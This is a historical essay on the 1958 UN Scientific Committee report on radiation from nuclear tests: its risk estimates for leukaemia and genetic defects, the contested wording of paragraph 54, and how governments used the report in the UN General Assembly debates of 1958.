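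The Committee did not choose between the two assumptions either. Its members wrote, in a passage that the N.Z. Press Association reported in August 1958, that the smallest amounts of radiation were "liable to cause deleterious genetic, and perhaps also somatic, effects". The word "perhaps" reflected the dispute about leukaemia. The members urged great caution because they might have underestimated the hazard, but added that they might also have exaggerated it.

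### Inherited defects

For genetic harm, the working group used only the assumption of no threshold. Geneticists broadly agreed that mutations (changes in the hereditary material) increased in proportion to the dose reaching the reproductive organs, and that nearly all of them were harmful. This view rested on animal experiments. The Federation said that studies of children born to survivors in Hiroshima and Nagasaki had been inconclusive, and warned that the animal results did not apply directly to people.

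The usual measure was the doubling dose, the dose that would produce as many mutations as occur spontaneously. It cannot be less than about 3 rem, because people receive about that much from natural sources in their first thirty years, and this radiation cannot cause more than all the spontaneous mutations. The working group used a range of 10 to 100 rem. It also needed the share of children already born with serious defects due to spontaneous mutation, which it put at 1 to 4 per cent.

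Suppose that everyone received the doubling dose between conception and the age of thirty, generation after generation. The number of affected births would eventually double. The group used a simplified population in which everybody has children at thirty and dies at seventy, so that three sevenths of the people alive at any time have yet to reproduce. The number of cases per person per rem is then:

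3/7 × (fraction of births affected) ÷ (doubling dose)

This gives 43 cases per million people per rem with 1 per cent and 100 rem, and about 1,710 with 4 per cent and 10 rem. The highest estimate of genetic harm is therefore about forty times the lowest, before accounting for any uncertainty in the dose.

### The report's yearly estimates

Annex D of the 1958 report contains estimates of the number of cases per year. An American telegram from May 1958, the State Department's *Telegram 1310 From USUN*, has the figures from a late draft. On the most unfavourable assumptions, continued tests could cause the following numbers of cases each year:

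- 2,000 to 30,000 cases of leukaemia
- 6,000 to 170,000 bone tumours
- 1,000 to 120,000 major genetic defects

The US mission to the United Nations, which sent the telegram, called these figures tentative. They add up to between 9,000 and 320,000 cases a year. The Soviet delegate later attributed to the Committee's findings a figure of 3,750,000 cases in a generation, which comes to 125,000 a year.

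The draft's leukaemia figures are five to six times as high as those in the working paper. The working group described the calculations in Annex D as approximate and more conservative, but thought the two methods gave results that were not far apart. This was fair by the standards of the subject, since the constants alone could vary by a larger factor.

### The totals in the working paper

The working group wanted to know how many people would ever fall ill because of one year of tests. On the linear no-threshold assumption, the calculation is a single multiplication:

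cases = constant × population × dose commitment

The leukaemia estimates are for a population of three billion. Under assumption (a), in which tests keep fallout at its 1958 level, the dose commitment to the marrow is 5.4 millirem for people who get their calcium from milk. This gives 23 × 3,000 × 0.0054, or about 370 cases (the population is in millions and the dose in rem). Under assumption (b), in which tests continue at the 1954–1958 average, the commitment is 73 millirem for people who get their calcium from rice, which gives about 5,000 cases. The paper gives 365 and 4,920 because it uses the unrounded constant of 22.5.

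The estimates of genetic effects used a population of five billion, presumably because the harm would appear over many generations as the population grew. Under assumption (b), with a dose of 5.3 millirem to the reproductive organs, the formula gives 1,140 cases with the lowest constant and about 45,000 with the highest. The paper reports 1,140 and 45,600. Under assumption (a), with 2.6 millirem, the formula gives about 560 and 22,000.

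| Total cases resulting from one year of exposure | Tests, assumption (a) | Tests, assumption (b) | Natural radiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia, milk diet | 365 | 820 | 6,800 |
| Leukaemia, rice diet | 2,190 | 4,920 | 6,800 |
| Major genetic effects, lowest constant | about 560 | 1,140 | 21,500 |
| Major genetic effects, highest constant | about 22,000 | 45,600 | 860,000 |

The leukaemia rows are calculated as if the entire world lived on one of the two diets, so the real total would lie between the two results. The figures look more exact than they are because the group left them almost unrounded so that readers could check the arithmetic, as it explained above the table.

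They also noted that the column for assumption (b) applied to each year from 1954 to 1958. Multiplying its figures by five gives about 4,100 to 24,600 cases of leukaemia and 5,700 to 228,000 genetic defects from the tests that had already taken place.

The group regarded these totals as "numbers that cannot be ruled out on the basis of present knowledge". It did not consider them the expected result, or even a likely one, because nobody could attach a probability to the assumptions behind them. This is a weaker claim than a forecast with a margin of error, because readers could not take the middle of the range as a best guess. For leukaemia, the range extended down to zero.

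Some later experts regarded the linear assumption as an upper limit. One of them, a witness in *Radiation Standards, Including Fallout*, a volume of US congressional hearings from 1962, cited the Committee's example and used strict proportionality to estimate that strontium-90 would cause at most 12,000 leukaemias over 30 to 40 years among 120 million survivors of a nuclear war. The working paper's constants give nearly the same number, about 11,600 over 35 years. But the assumption was an upper limit only for the shape of the relation between dose and disease. The constant of proportionality could still be too low, for example if the risk lasted longer than 15 years. The draft report also warned that children, embryos and foetuses were probably especially sensitive.

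The totals had weaker official standing than the yearly estimates. The Committee had not accepted the working paper, and the paper stated that the total number of cases did not appear in Annex D or elsewhere in the report. It was therefore wrong to attribute to the Committee the finding that a year of tests would cause up to 45,600 genetic defects, although the calculation used the Committee's data.

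The table also omits carbon-14. For the 40 to 80 millirem expected from carbon-14 produced by the tests up to 1958, the group's formula would give between 8,600 and 680,000 genetic defects, considerably more than for all the other fallout from those tests. Whether to include these defects was one of the main differences between the working paper and the calculations that two well-known scientists had already published.

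### Pauling, Sakharov and Teller

Linus Pauling, an American chemist and winner of the 1954 Nobel Prize, used worldwide estimates of the harm to campaign against the tests. In 1957 he estimated that they had caused 10,000 people to die or be dying of leukaemia, which is within the range that follows from the working paper. In April 1958 he said that carbon-14 from the tests so far would cause about five million children to be born with defects over the next 300 generations. That is about seven times the highest estimate that follows from the working group's dose and constants.

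In a 1958 article in a Soviet atomic energy journal, Andrei Sakharov, one of the chief designers of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, estimated that each megaton exploded would produce about 10,000 victims, about two thirds of them from carbon-14. That made about 500,000 victims for the 50 megatons he assumed had been exploded so far. He counted cancers and other illness as well as hereditary disease. The article was partly a reply to American claims that "clean" bombs, which get most of their energy from fusion, would make testing harmless. Such bombs produce fewer of the fission products found in fallout, but fusion releases large numbers of neutrons, which create carbon-14.

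Edward Teller, the physicist most closely associated with the American hydrogen bomb, based his argument on the risk to an individual. In *Our Nuclear Future* (1958), he and Albert Latter compared the danger of worldwide fallout to that of being an ounce overweight or smoking a cigarette every two months. Teller also questioned whether such small doses did any harm at all. If doses below some threshold were harmless, fallout might not produce the victims Pauling and Sakharov had estimated.

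But even if there is no threshold, the same figures can support both sides' arguments. If all tests had stopped at the end of 1958, people on a milk diet exposed to average worldwide fallout would have received a lifetime marrow dose of at most 83 millirem. At 23 cases of leukaemia per million people per rem, that is a risk of about 2 in a million. The ordinary risk of developing the disease over seventy years, at the Federation's rate, was about 1 in 200. Nobody would change their habits over the added risk, and no doctor could tell which cases fallout had caused. Across three billion people, however, a risk of 2 in a million amounts to almost 6,000 cases.

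The Federation of American Scientists had made this point in 1957 by drawing two opposite conclusions, both correct, from the same data. One was that continued testing would eventually give the average person's bones about as much radiation as the walls of a brick house do, or one two-thousandth of the smallest dose known to have been followed by bone cancer. The other was that the tests up to 1956 would cause leukaemia or bone cancer in 60,000 people, if harm is proportional to dose. The Federation's committee thought that calling the risk either "negligible" or "alarming" oversimplified it, and that decisions about testing should rest mainly on other grounds.

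Comparisons with everyday risks were accurate for the average person in a rich country, but less so for others. A person who lived mainly on rice would face a leukaemia risk from fallout of about 1 in 6,400 if testing continued indefinitely under assumption (b). Most people exposed to fallout also had no say in the tests, whereas people choose whether to smoke. Pauling's largest totals were uncertain because they depended on harm to people thousands of years in the future, whose numbers and medicine nobody could predict.

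Like opponents of testing, Charles Dunham, who headed the AEC's division of biology and medicine, used totals. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Effect of Fallout*, he told Congress in May 1959 that past tests might cause 500 "greater or lesser tragedies" a year in the United States over the next thirty years, and that the number could reach 2,900 a year if atmospheric testing continued at the same rate.

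### What later evidence changed

The first doubts about the constants arose within months. In December 1958 the Swedish delegate told the UN General Assembly that, according to recent research, mutations might not be proportional to the dose when people received it slowly. He added that if leukaemia also began with a mutation, the long-term effect of small amounts of strontium and caesium might prove negligible. By 1962 the evidence was stronger. According to a statement in *Radiation Standards, Including Fallout*, a dose received slowly caused only a quarter, or perhaps a sixth, as many mutations as the same dose received quickly. In 1990 a National Academies committee concluded that animal studies gave good reason to expect a similar reduction for cancer, but that the human data were insufficient to confirm it.

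The best human evidence still comes from the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. *Eight decades of research on the long-term health effects of radiation* (Kamiya, Sakata and Rajaraman, 2025) reports that leukaemia peaked six to eight years after the bombings and then declined rapidly, but that some excess risk has persisted for more than fifty years. The 15-year limit was too short, although it covered the worst period. Leukaemia cases rise more steeply at high doses than at low ones, so a straight line drawn from high doses would overstate the risk from fallout. For solid cancers (tumours in organs such as the lung, stomach or breast), a straight line fits well, with signs of some upward curvature. Studies of about 77,000 children of survivors have so far found no hereditary effect. This counts against the higher genetic constants more than the lower ones. If both parents of each child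 had received 10 rem, the lowest constant would imply fewer than 80 affected people among all their descendants, too few to detect.

In its 2007 recommendations, the International Commission on Radiological Protection put the risk of leukaemia from low doses at about 42 cases per million people per rem, nearly twice the working group's 23. Its figure for hereditary disease is about 20, below the working group's range, though it covers only two generations. The largest change is the addition of solid cancers, which the working group left out. Excess deaths from them appeared only about ten years after the bombings, too late to be clear in 1958. The Commission's figure for all cancers, weighted for severity, is about 550. This gives nearly 9,000 cases for each year of testing when applied to three billion people and the 5.3 millirem of assumption (b), more than ten times the leukaemia total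 for a milk diet.

These numbers still rest on the linear no-threshold assumption, because no study is large enough to measure the effect of a few millirem. In a 2000 assessment of the health effects of nuclear tests, Burkart concluded that global fallout caused only a small fraction of the harm from all radiation, and expected no noticeable increase in cancer or genetic disease. Under the linear assumption, thousands of extra cases a year could occur worldwide without being noticeable.

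## How the committee worded its conclusion on nuclear tests

The estimates were too wide to settle whether the tests should stop, and the Committee had no mandate to recommend that they should. Its conclusion, in paragraph 54 of chapter VII, the last chapter of the 1958 report, nevertheless mentions stopping them. The members adopted this paragraph at their session in New York from 9 to 13 June 1958. They rejected two other proposals, one from the Soviet Union and one from India, and printed both in footnotes.

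### What the members agreed about radiation

The committee's members begin the last chapter of the 1958 report by admitting that they knew too little to evaluate every hazard accurately. They thought fallout particularly important because it was a recent source of radiation and worried many people, but believed a complete evaluation had to cover all sources. The Asian-African Legal Consultative Committee's *Report of the Sixth Session* (1964) includes long extracts from the chapter.

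The committee was surest about heredity, where it accepted that every dose does some harm. It wrote of the present generation's responsibilities because the people harmed would belong to later generations. It also wrote that continued small exposures might seriously harm a few people and slightly affect the intelligence or lifespan of most of the population. Counts of inherited defects leave out this wider effect, which could also be serious, but nobody knew how to estimate it.

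They knew much less about harm to the exposed people themselves. In adults, doctors had difficulty detecting any effect from a single dose below 25 to 50 rem, or from continuous exposure below 100 times the natural level. Some of the human evidence was also contradictory. American radiologists seemed to die younger than other doctors, but British studies found no such difference.

The members treated this ignorance as a reason for caution. According to the N.Z. Press Association, they reasoned that radiation damage appears late and often looks like damage from other causes, so even a slow rise in radioactivity might harm large populations before anyone could identify radiation as the cause. They added that only intensive research could show whether their estimate was too low or too high.

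### The drafts and the votes

The adopted paragraph began as a Belgian draft. By the middle of May, a month before the session, the American mission to the United Nations had quoted its central words in a telegram to Washington. According to the mission, the State Department considered the Belgian text the "best obtainable under circumstances in committee", which implies that American officials would have preferred something else. At least one government was therefore weighing the wording of a scientific conclusion before the scientists voted on it.

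Not all American officials saw the report as a threat. In the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 1259 From USUN*, sent in early May, Ambassador Henry Cabot Lodge urged Washington to fully support the Committee's scientific conclusions. He thought officials had lost the respect of informed people by repeatedly belittling fallout, and that calling the hazard "negligible" had become counterproductive. Lodge also noted that the timing was awkward, since the Soviet Union had just completed a series of tests and the United States was beginning one.

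The Soviet draft would have had the Committee call for an "immediate cessation of test explosions of nuclear weapons". In the circumstances Lodge described, an immediate halt would have interrupted the American series with little short-run disadvantage to the Soviet Union. The Indian draft would have had the Committee declare that nuclear tests were then the main source of the rise in worldwide contamination.

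The N.Z. Press Association's dispatch, printed in a New Zealand newspaper on 11 August 1958, lists the votes by country. The United Arab Republic, a new union of Egypt and Syria, had taken over Egypt's seat.

| Members | Soviet draft | Indian draft |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, United Arab Republic | For | Abstained |
| India | Abstained | For |
| Brazil, France, Japan, United States | Against | For |
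| Canada | Against | Abstained |
| Belgium | Abstained | Abstained |
| Argentina, Australia, Mexico, Sweden, United Kingdom | Against | Against |
| **Total** | **3 for, 10 against, 2 abstentions** | **5 for, 5 against, 5 abstentions** |

According to the dispatch, these lists come from the report's footnotes. Each accounts for all fifteen members exactly once, so they are at least consistent. In December 1958 the Soviet delegate, Valerian Zorin, also cited the footnote on page 41 of the printed report that contains his country's draft.

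No country voted for both drafts. The Indian draft failed on a tie, so it would probably have passed if one of the Soviet draft's three supporters had voted for it. Those three may have thought it too weak, because it stated the source of contamination without calling for any action. This may also explain the otherwise surprising American vote in favour, since a government could accept that tests were the main cause of rising contamination and still maintain that it needed them.

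The statement was also hard to dispute, because the Committee had said in an earlier chapter that the other possible sources of contamination, radioactive waste and accidents, gave negligible doses. Britain, Sweden and the other three opponents probably voted against the Indian draft because it singled out the tests in a conclusion about radiation in general, not because they thought it false.

### The adopted paragraph, clause by clause

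Paragraph 54 begins with the contamination from nuclear explosions, which the members described as "a growing increment to world-wide radiation levels". The measurements supported this finding, but the paragraph does not say how large the increment was. By the Committee's figures, stratospheric fallout from the weapons already exploded would give the reproductive organs 10 millirem over thirty years, about a third of one per cent of the natural dose. The bone marrow of people on a rice diet would receive 960 millirem over seventy years, or about 14 per cent of the natural dose. The increment was also growing. Strontium in the bones of unborn children gave them less than 1 per cent as much radiation as natural sources did, but this would eventually reach some 10 per cent if tests continued at the same rate.

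The members then wrote of "new and largely unknown hazards" to people alive and yet to be born. The hazards were new because strontium-90 had not been present in human bone before the nuclear age. "Largely unknown" accurately reflects how little anyone knew about low doses, but it is more alarming than "uncertain", the term the members used for their numerical estimates.

The committee next remarked that such hazards are "beyond the control of the exposed persons". This is true, but lack of control does not affect how much illness fallout causes. A child who drinks contaminated milk receives the same dose whether or not anybody asked the parents. The remark matters only to readers who believe that imposing a risk on people is worse than letting them choose it. Most people do believe this, but it is a moral judgement, and the committee relied on it without stating it.

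The Committee then concluded, in paragraph 54, that "all steps designed to minimise irradiation of human populations" would benefit health. This follows if every dose does some harm, whatever the size of the harm, so it does not depend on the Committee's estimate of the hazard. That estimate comes three paragraphs later, with the warning about wide margins of uncertainty.

The conclusion depends on the assumption that no dose of radiation is safe. The members accepted this for mutations but left it open for leukaemia, yet they wrote that the steps "will act to the benefit of human health", not that they might. If radiation were harmless below some threshold, and fallout had kept everyone under it, ending the tests would not have benefited health. The experts who later doubted the assumption were therefore doubting the basis of the conclusion as well as the figures.

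Taken literally, the sentence is also too broad. A hospital that scrapped its X-ray machines would reduce irradiation but leave its patients worse off. The members addressed this in the next sentence by giving two examples of beneficial steps: avoiding "unnecessary exposure" in medicine, industry and other peaceful uses, and "the cessation of contamination of the environment by explosions of nuclear weapons".

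This second phrase refers to ending contamination, whereas the Soviet draft sought to end test explosions altogether. The American mission noticed that the United States could therefore reply that it was developing bombs that would not contaminate the environment. As Lodge had seen, this was a weak answer because these "clean" bombs would still produce carbon-14. The Committee's wording was also compatible with tests deep underground that released nothing into the air. The 1963 treaty, which left underground tests legal, is closer to paragraph 54 than to the Soviet draft.

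In the last sentence, the committee acknowledged that effective control of all these sources required "national and international decisions which lie outside the scope of its work". It thus left governments to decide whether and when to stop testing, what the tests were worth militarily, and how to verify a ban. In disarmament talks, "control" was also the usual word for inspection, which Western governments demanded as a condition of any agreement, so the sentence may have suited them for that reason too.

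### Why X-rays stand beside bomb tests

The committee had a scientific basis for pairing medical X-rays with nuclear tests. Radiation from an X-ray machine damages cells in the same way as radiation from caesium-137. The members also pointed out that if doctors irradiate some people before or during their reproductive years, the resulting mutations eventually spread through the whole population. An assessment of fallout alone would also have left out X-rays, usually the larger source of exposure in countries with modern medicine.

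The pairing also had political advantages. It made the paragraph about radiation rather than armaments. The British had argued in 1955 that mutations from peaceful uses deserved as much concern as those from fallout, and because the sentence also mentioned X-rays, they could regard that view as accepted.

The Committee treated the two examples differently, however. It qualified medical exposure with the word "unnecessary", which implies that some of it is worth having, but added no such qualification for the tests. This is consistent within an assessment of health. The benefit of an X-ray is to health, so the Committee could take it into account, but it could not consider military security, the claimed benefit of a weapons test. Still, a government that considered its tests necessary would have found that view acknowledged only in the general disclaimer at the end.

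The members also chose their verbs carefully. In the chapter on genetics, they advised that exposures to radiation "should be reduced wherever possible", which covers fallout as well as X-rays, and that people should carefully weigh the benefits and hazards of medical and industrial procedures. In paragraph 54, where they mentioned the tests by name, they did not use "should" and wrote only that certain steps would benefit health.

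### How neutral the paragraph was

The Soviet draft follows from paragraph 54 only if one also assumes that nothing gained by testing is worth the harm. The Committee had no evidence on this. Its members were mostly physicists, physicians and biologists, and the resolution that created it had not asked for an opinion on defence. The adopted text is non-prescriptive in this respect, since a government could accept all of it and keep testing without contradicting itself.

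The conclusion was much less neutral in its likely effect than in its wording. Nuclear tests have no health benefits, so any accurate statement about their effects on health had to count against testing. In May, the American mission warned Washington that people inside and outside the United Nations would take the conclusion as a call to suspend tests for medical reasons. It doubted that stressing the uncertainty of the estimates would help, because critics would answer that it was better to err on the side of safety.

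The first headlines confirmed this. The New Zealand newspaper headlined its story "Stopping A-Tests Would Benefit Health", and the opening sentence mentions neither X-rays nor the limits of the Committee's work. The conclusion appears further down, nearly in full, with the medical example and the disclaimer. The summary was accurate but incomplete, since the members had written that ending contamination from the tests would benefit health.

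Leaving the tests out of the conclusion would not have been neutral either. Governments had created the Committee because of fallout, and its members had said that fallout was particularly important to assess. If they had recommended fewer X-rays without mentioning the tests, readers could reasonably have suspected pressure from the nuclear powers.

Zorin told the UN General Assembly in December 1958 that the Committee had found it imperative to halt contamination by nuclear test explosions, and that the Soviet text had merely made the point "more forthrightly than the paragraph adopted by the majority". He was right that the adopted paragraph gives a health reason for stopping, but the members did not call stopping imperative. They used that word elsewhere in the chapter, for the need to collect information on groups such as uranium miners who were exposed to low doses for long periods.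 Nor did they write "immediate", so the paragraph was compatible with a ban that came only after years of negotiation over inspection.

### Mandate or science

Rolf Sievert, the Swedish delegate and the physicist after whom the modern unit of dose is named, gave a different account. He told the General Assembly that the disagreement over paragraph 54 had mainly concerned the Committee's terms of reference, and that the members had remained unanimous on the scientific substance. He credited their harmony to the strictly scientific nature of the discussions.

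The texts mostly support him. As reported in the press, neither rival draft contradicts a dose or risk estimate in the report. The ten countries that voted against the Soviet draft accepted a paragraph that explicitly states the health benefit of stopping contamination, but they refused to make that benefit the basis for a demand.

The votes matched the governments' foreign policies fairly closely. Only the Soviet Union, its ally Czechoslovakia and the United Arab Republic supported the Soviet draft. The United States and all its allies on the Committee voted against it, except Belgium, which had proposed the alternative text. Members could read the mandate in good faith and still find that it required what their governments wanted. The discussions were not strictly scientific either. On 13 June the representative of the United Arab Republic, A. Halawani, warned the Committee that if France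 tested weapons in the Sahara, sandstorms would expose African countries to grave contamination. His claim about how fallout travels was plainly also an objection to French plans.

The report also made agreement on the science easier by leaving many questions open. Higuchi's *Political Fallout* uses English, Russian and Japanese sources to discuss how scientific communities in the 1950s differed in the ways they arrived at knowledge about fallout. Committee members who believed in a threshold for leukaemia and members who did not could endorse the same chapter, because it committed them to neither view. Their unanimity is good evidence that they accepted the measurements and the range of possible harm, but weak evidence that they agreed on where in that range the actual harm lay.

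### What the footnotes did

The members adopted the report as a whole unanimously, although some of them had wanted to replace one of its conclusions. The footnotes made this easier by recording the Soviet and Indian proposals and the votes on them. The Soviet and Indian representatives could therefore vote for the report without abandoning their proposals, and the majority did not have to weaken its text further to win them over. Without the footnotes, the Soviet Union might have voted against the report or issued its own statement, and its opponents could then have dismissed the whole dispute over fallout as a quarrel between East and West.

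The footnotes also showed how limited the disagreement was. They recorded how each country had voted and showed that the members had divided over one paragraph, with the rejected drafts concerning what to say about the tests rather than how much strontium-90 had fallen. Omitting the votes would have made the committee look more united, but governments would have known of the split anyway because their own representatives had taken part in it.

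The drawback of this arrangement was that both sides could quote the Committee in their favour. Opponents of testing could cite the benefit to health, and defenders could cite the disclaimer or the ten votes against an immediate end to the tests. The members had settled the text by 13 June but decided that the United Nations would not distribute it until 10 August, so governments that knew the contents had eight weeks to prepare their replies.

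## How governments used the report at the United Nations in 1958

The United Nations released the 1958 report together with the working paper. The General Assembly had asked the Committee to have the report ready for the second conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, which opened in Geneva that September. The report came out while the Conference of Experts, also in Geneva, was still discussing how to detect nuclear tests.

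### The first press report

In its State Department telegram of May 1958, the American mission to the United Nations listed seven findings that it thought might alarm the public, and feared that the press and other governments would quote them without the Committee's qualifications. The N.Z. Press Association dispatch of 10 August, sent from New York, contains three of the seven: that the smallest doses may do harm, that the damage appears late, and that a slow rise in radioactivity could injure many people before anyone identified the cause. It omits the higher doses to rice eaters, the sensitivity of children, the possible effect on intelligence, and all the estimates of cases.

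It also includes most of the qualifications, among them that the estimates had wide margins of uncertainty and might exaggerate the hazard. The mission was therefore right about the headline, which presented the report as a case for stopping tests, but wrong about the rest of the story, at least in this instance. The Christchurch newspaper that carried the dispatch put it on page nine. One agency story is weak evidence of the reaction elsewhere, and papers in Tokyo or Moscow may well have chosen other passages.

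The mission had also advised that if Washington was moving toward a suspension of tests, it was "of overriding importance" to announce the new policy before the report came out. Otherwise, the mission thought, the government should prepare a constructive reply that took the medical problems fully into account. President Eisenhower did not offer a one-year suspension until 22 August, twelve days after the release and one day after the Conference of Experts ended.

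### The report in the disarmament debate

The General Assembly dealt with the tests and the report separately. Both went to its First Committee, which handles political and security questions and includes every member state, 81 at the time. Delegates debated the tests in October, as part of disarmament, and took up the report in December. They voted on whether to call for an end to testing a month before they formally discussed its effects on health.

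The report was still among the reasons for urgency that the First Committee's rapporteur, Franz Matsch of Austria, gave when he summarised the first debate at the UN General Assembly's *779th Plenary Meeting* (1958) on 4 November. He listed, without ranking them, the concern about tests in all countries, the conclusion of the report, the Conference of Experts' finding that monitoring a ban was technically practicable, and the opening of political talks between the three nuclear powers in Geneva on 31 October.

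In the speeches that followed his summary, delegates argued mostly over inspection, the West's need for nuclear weapons, and whether a halt to testing should be permanent. Czechoslovakia's delegate, Nosek, was one of the few to mention radiation. He said a permanent end to the explosions would prevent any further rise in radiation levels, free money for peaceful uses, and hinder the development of new weapons.

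Hardly anyone questioned the health findings either. One exception was the Spanish delegate, de Lequerica, who warned at the UN General Assembly's *First Committee 954th Meeting* (1958), on 20 October, against hasty action over the "alleged danger of atomic radiation", because first impressions could mislead. On 4 November the American and British delegates did not dispute that fallout was harmful, but argued that halting tests without inspection would endanger their security. Canada's delegate had made the same point in October, saying that the West needed nuclear weapons to offset the larger conventional forces of the Soviet Union and its allies. The American mission had doubted in May that the public would accept some radiation for the sake of Western defence, and the Western delegates did not ask the public to accept it in these speeches.

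### Four draft resolutions on tests

The First Committee had four drafts on nuclear tests before it. The table gives the votes in the order for, against and abstaining.

| Sponsors | What they asked of the nuclear powers | First Committee, night of 31 October | Plenary, 4 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Stop tests immediately and negotiate an agreement | No vote | No vote |
| India, Yugoslavia and twelve others | Stop tests immediately, until they agree on controls | 26–36–19 (main paragraph only) | 27–41–13 |
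| United States, United Kingdom and fifteen others | Make every effort to agree on a suspension under effective international control, and not test during the talks | 49–9–23 | 49–9–22 |
| Austria, Japan and Sweden | Report any agreement to the Assembly, which hoped the talks would succeed | 52–9–19 | 55–9–12 |

All nine votes against the American-led draft came from the Soviet Union and its allies. The Assembly also adopted two resolutions with no votes against them. One welcomed talks on how to prevent surprise attacks, and the other opened the Disarmament Commission to all 81 members.

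The First Committee voted late at night because many delegates wanted a result on the day the Geneva talks opened. The UN General Assembly's *First Committee 970th Meeting* (1958) records that a Dutch motion to close the debate on tests failed with 27 votes for, 27 against and 27 abstentions. The United States then won priority for its own draft by 45 votes to 25, although India had submitted its text first. Ceylon's delegate had objected that if the First Committee voted on the more detailed Indian text first and rejected it, its supporters could still vote for the American one, but they would not have that choice if the American draft came first.

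After the main paragraph of the Indian-led draft failed, India withdrew the rest and the Soviet Union decided not to press its own draft. According to a telegram from the US Mission to the UN (1958), the Soviet delegation claimed that those who wanted the tests to stop had already shown it by voting for the Indian paragraph. India and its co-sponsors tried again in the plenary four days later and lost by a similar margin.

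The sponsors of the Indian-led draft accepted that a ban needed international controls, but they disagreed with the United States about what should happen if the Geneva talks failed. They had revised their text so that tests would stop "until" the powers reached agreement. The American delegate, Henry Cabot Lodge, took this to mean that tests would have to stay suspended indefinitely even without controls, which he called "totally impractical and highly dangerous". Earlier in the plenary debate, India's delegate, Lall, had argued that the Assembly should urge the talks to succeed and not plan for their failure, and that the enlarged Disarmament Commission could take up the question if they did fail. When Lall made a similar point on 31 October, Venezuela's delegate objected that a government that wanted to resume testing would have to ask the Assembly's permission against great moral pressure.

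The Soviet bloc, by contrast, worried that the American-led draft would only pause testing. The United States and Britain had offered to suspend tests for one year from 31 October, and to renew the suspension each year only if an inspection system was working and disarmament was progressing satisfactorily. Nosek told the UN General Assembly that a year was just the time needed to evaluate the last tests and prepare the next series. Albania's delegate predicted that testing would resume with greater intensity to make up for lost time.

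The Albanian delegate did not connect this prediction with the Committee's estimates, but they imply that it mattered for health. If there is no threshold, cancelling a year of tests would prevent all the cases that the working paper attributed to those tests, while postponing them would prevent none. The difference between "suspension" and "cessation", which Canada's delegate dismissed as semantics, therefore mattered for health as well as for the arms race.

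### How the Committee's members voted in the Assembly

The fifteen countries on the Committee had voted in June on a Soviet proposal to call for an immediate end to tests. Those votes can be roughly compared with their votes in November on the Indian-led draft.

The Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia and the United Arab Republic supported both the Soviet proposal in the Committee in June and the later Indian-led draft in the Assembly. India abstained on the first and voted for the second, which it had helped to write. Belgium abstained on the first and opposed the second. Japan, Mexico and Sweden opposed the first and abstained on the second. The other seven countries opposed both.

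The two texts differed, since the Indian-led draft included controls and the Soviet proposal, as the press quoted it, did not. But the change by Japan, Mexico and Sweden fits Sievert's explanation that the Committee had mainly been arguing about its terms of reference. A government could think scientists should not demand an end to testing, yet not firmly oppose the same demand from governments. The United States, Britain and France voted against an immediate halt in both places, so the comparison does not support this explanation for them.

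### The debate on the report, 5 December

The First Committee took up the report on 5 December and discussed it at four meetings over four days. All six delegations that spoke at the first meeting praised the report but drew attention to different parts of it.

Lall, opening for India, considered the numerical estimates of hazard one of the most important parts of the report, though they were approximate, and complained about the data behind them. The Committee had found that most strontium-90 fell between 10 and 50 degrees north, where a large share of the world's people lived, yet countries in those latitudes reported considerably different values. The Committee had received no information from a large part of the world. Lall said this was not the Committee's fault, presumably because the Assembly's rules excluded mainland China.

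Lall told the UN General Assembly that the report repeatedly emphasised an "imperative need to reduce radiation levels throughout the world". This is stronger than the advice in the genetics chapter, that exposures should be reduced wherever possible. He did not quote the Committee's sentence on the health benefit of ending contamination from tests. He was presenting a resolution that India had sponsored jointly with the United States and Britain, and he hoped for unanimous support, so he had a good reason not to reopen the argument over tests. He said, however, that the Committee's work must go on at least as long as the tests did.

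The American delegate, Barco, stressed the uncertainty of the report's estimates and their close agreement with those of the US National Academy of Sciences. He described the American contribution to the research, including the analysis of about 25,000 samples. He expected the report to be useful to doctors, engineers and safety experts, and said it gave governments a better basis for their own evaluations. He hoped research would master the risks of the peaceful uses of nuclear energy. In the official record of his speech, a summary, not a transcript, he mentions neither fallout nor weapons tests.

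Fourie, of South Africa, was also impressed by the Committee's warning about wide margins of uncertainty. He correctly noted that much of the existing hazard came from medical, industrial and other civil uses, and argued that the new International Atomic Energy Agency should therefore have the main responsibility for safety standards. He accepted that fallout from weapons lay outside the Agency's field.

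The French delegate, Giscard d'Estaing, proposed a similar division of labour, in which the World Health Organization would study medical radiation, other agencies would deal with industry, and the Committee would keep its report up to date on the same budget. He did not mention weapons tests either. France was preparing its first test, which it carried out in the Sahara in February 1960.

Zorin spoke next, for the Soviet Union, and said that the report had political as well as scientific significance. He used the finding that fallout was uneven to argue that American tests did the most harm to people outside the United States. He said that Pacific islanders drank contaminated rainwater, and that the United States tested in spring and summer, when winds and ocean currents tended to run toward Asia and high pressure over the North Pacific protected American territory. He also cited a warning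 by Arab scientists that French tests would contaminate the sources of the Nile.

The argument about winds applies at most to debris from Pacific tests that stayed in the lower atmosphere. Stratospheric fallout also came down on the United States, and tests in Nevada left debris directly on the country. Zorin did not mention Soviet tests, although the Soviet Union had exploded a series of large weapons in the Arctic that autumn.

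Sievert said, without naming a country, that Sweden had recorded unusually heavy fallout in the past few months and that radioactivity in the upper air had reached five times the previous maximum. He said some of the fallout particles were so radioactive that they could kill all the cells touching them within a few hours. The Soviet test series was the most likely source.

Sievert used this to show how quickly the evidence was changing. Research on mutations suggested that small doses over long periods might do less harm than the Committee had assumed. But the new particles made short-lived fallout look more dangerous, and the working paper had only a crude estimate for it. He was the only one of the six speakers to report new evidence that would raise some of the estimates and lower others.

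The American and Soviet delegates cited passages three paragraphs apart in the Committee's last chapter. Zorin, the Soviet delegate, cited paragraph 54, on the benefit of ending contamination from tests, but overstated it as an imperative. He did not mention that the same paragraph also names medical X-rays, or that paragraph 57 describes wide margins of uncertainty. Barco, the American delegate, cited the uncertainty but not the benefit. Each selection was useful to the delegate's government, but neither speech alone gave a good idea of what the Committee had written.

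### The Soviet figure of 3,750,000 cases

Zorin also gave the largest number in the debate. He said the Committee's findings indicated that continued testing at the present rate could cause 3,750,000 cases of leukaemia, bone cancer and serious genetic damage within one generation. He gave no range and did not explain the calculation.

Zorin's figure cannot come from the totals in the United Nations working paper. By the paper's estimates, thirty years of tests at the 1954–1958 average would cause at most 147,600 cases of leukaemia and 1,368,000 genetic defects, about 1.5 million cases in all. Zorin's figure is two and a half times as high. The paper's total also includes people who would fall ill long after those thirty years, so the number within one generation would be smaller. With the paper's lowest constants and a milk diet, the total is about 59,000, and it is lower still assuming a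 threshold dose for leukaemia.

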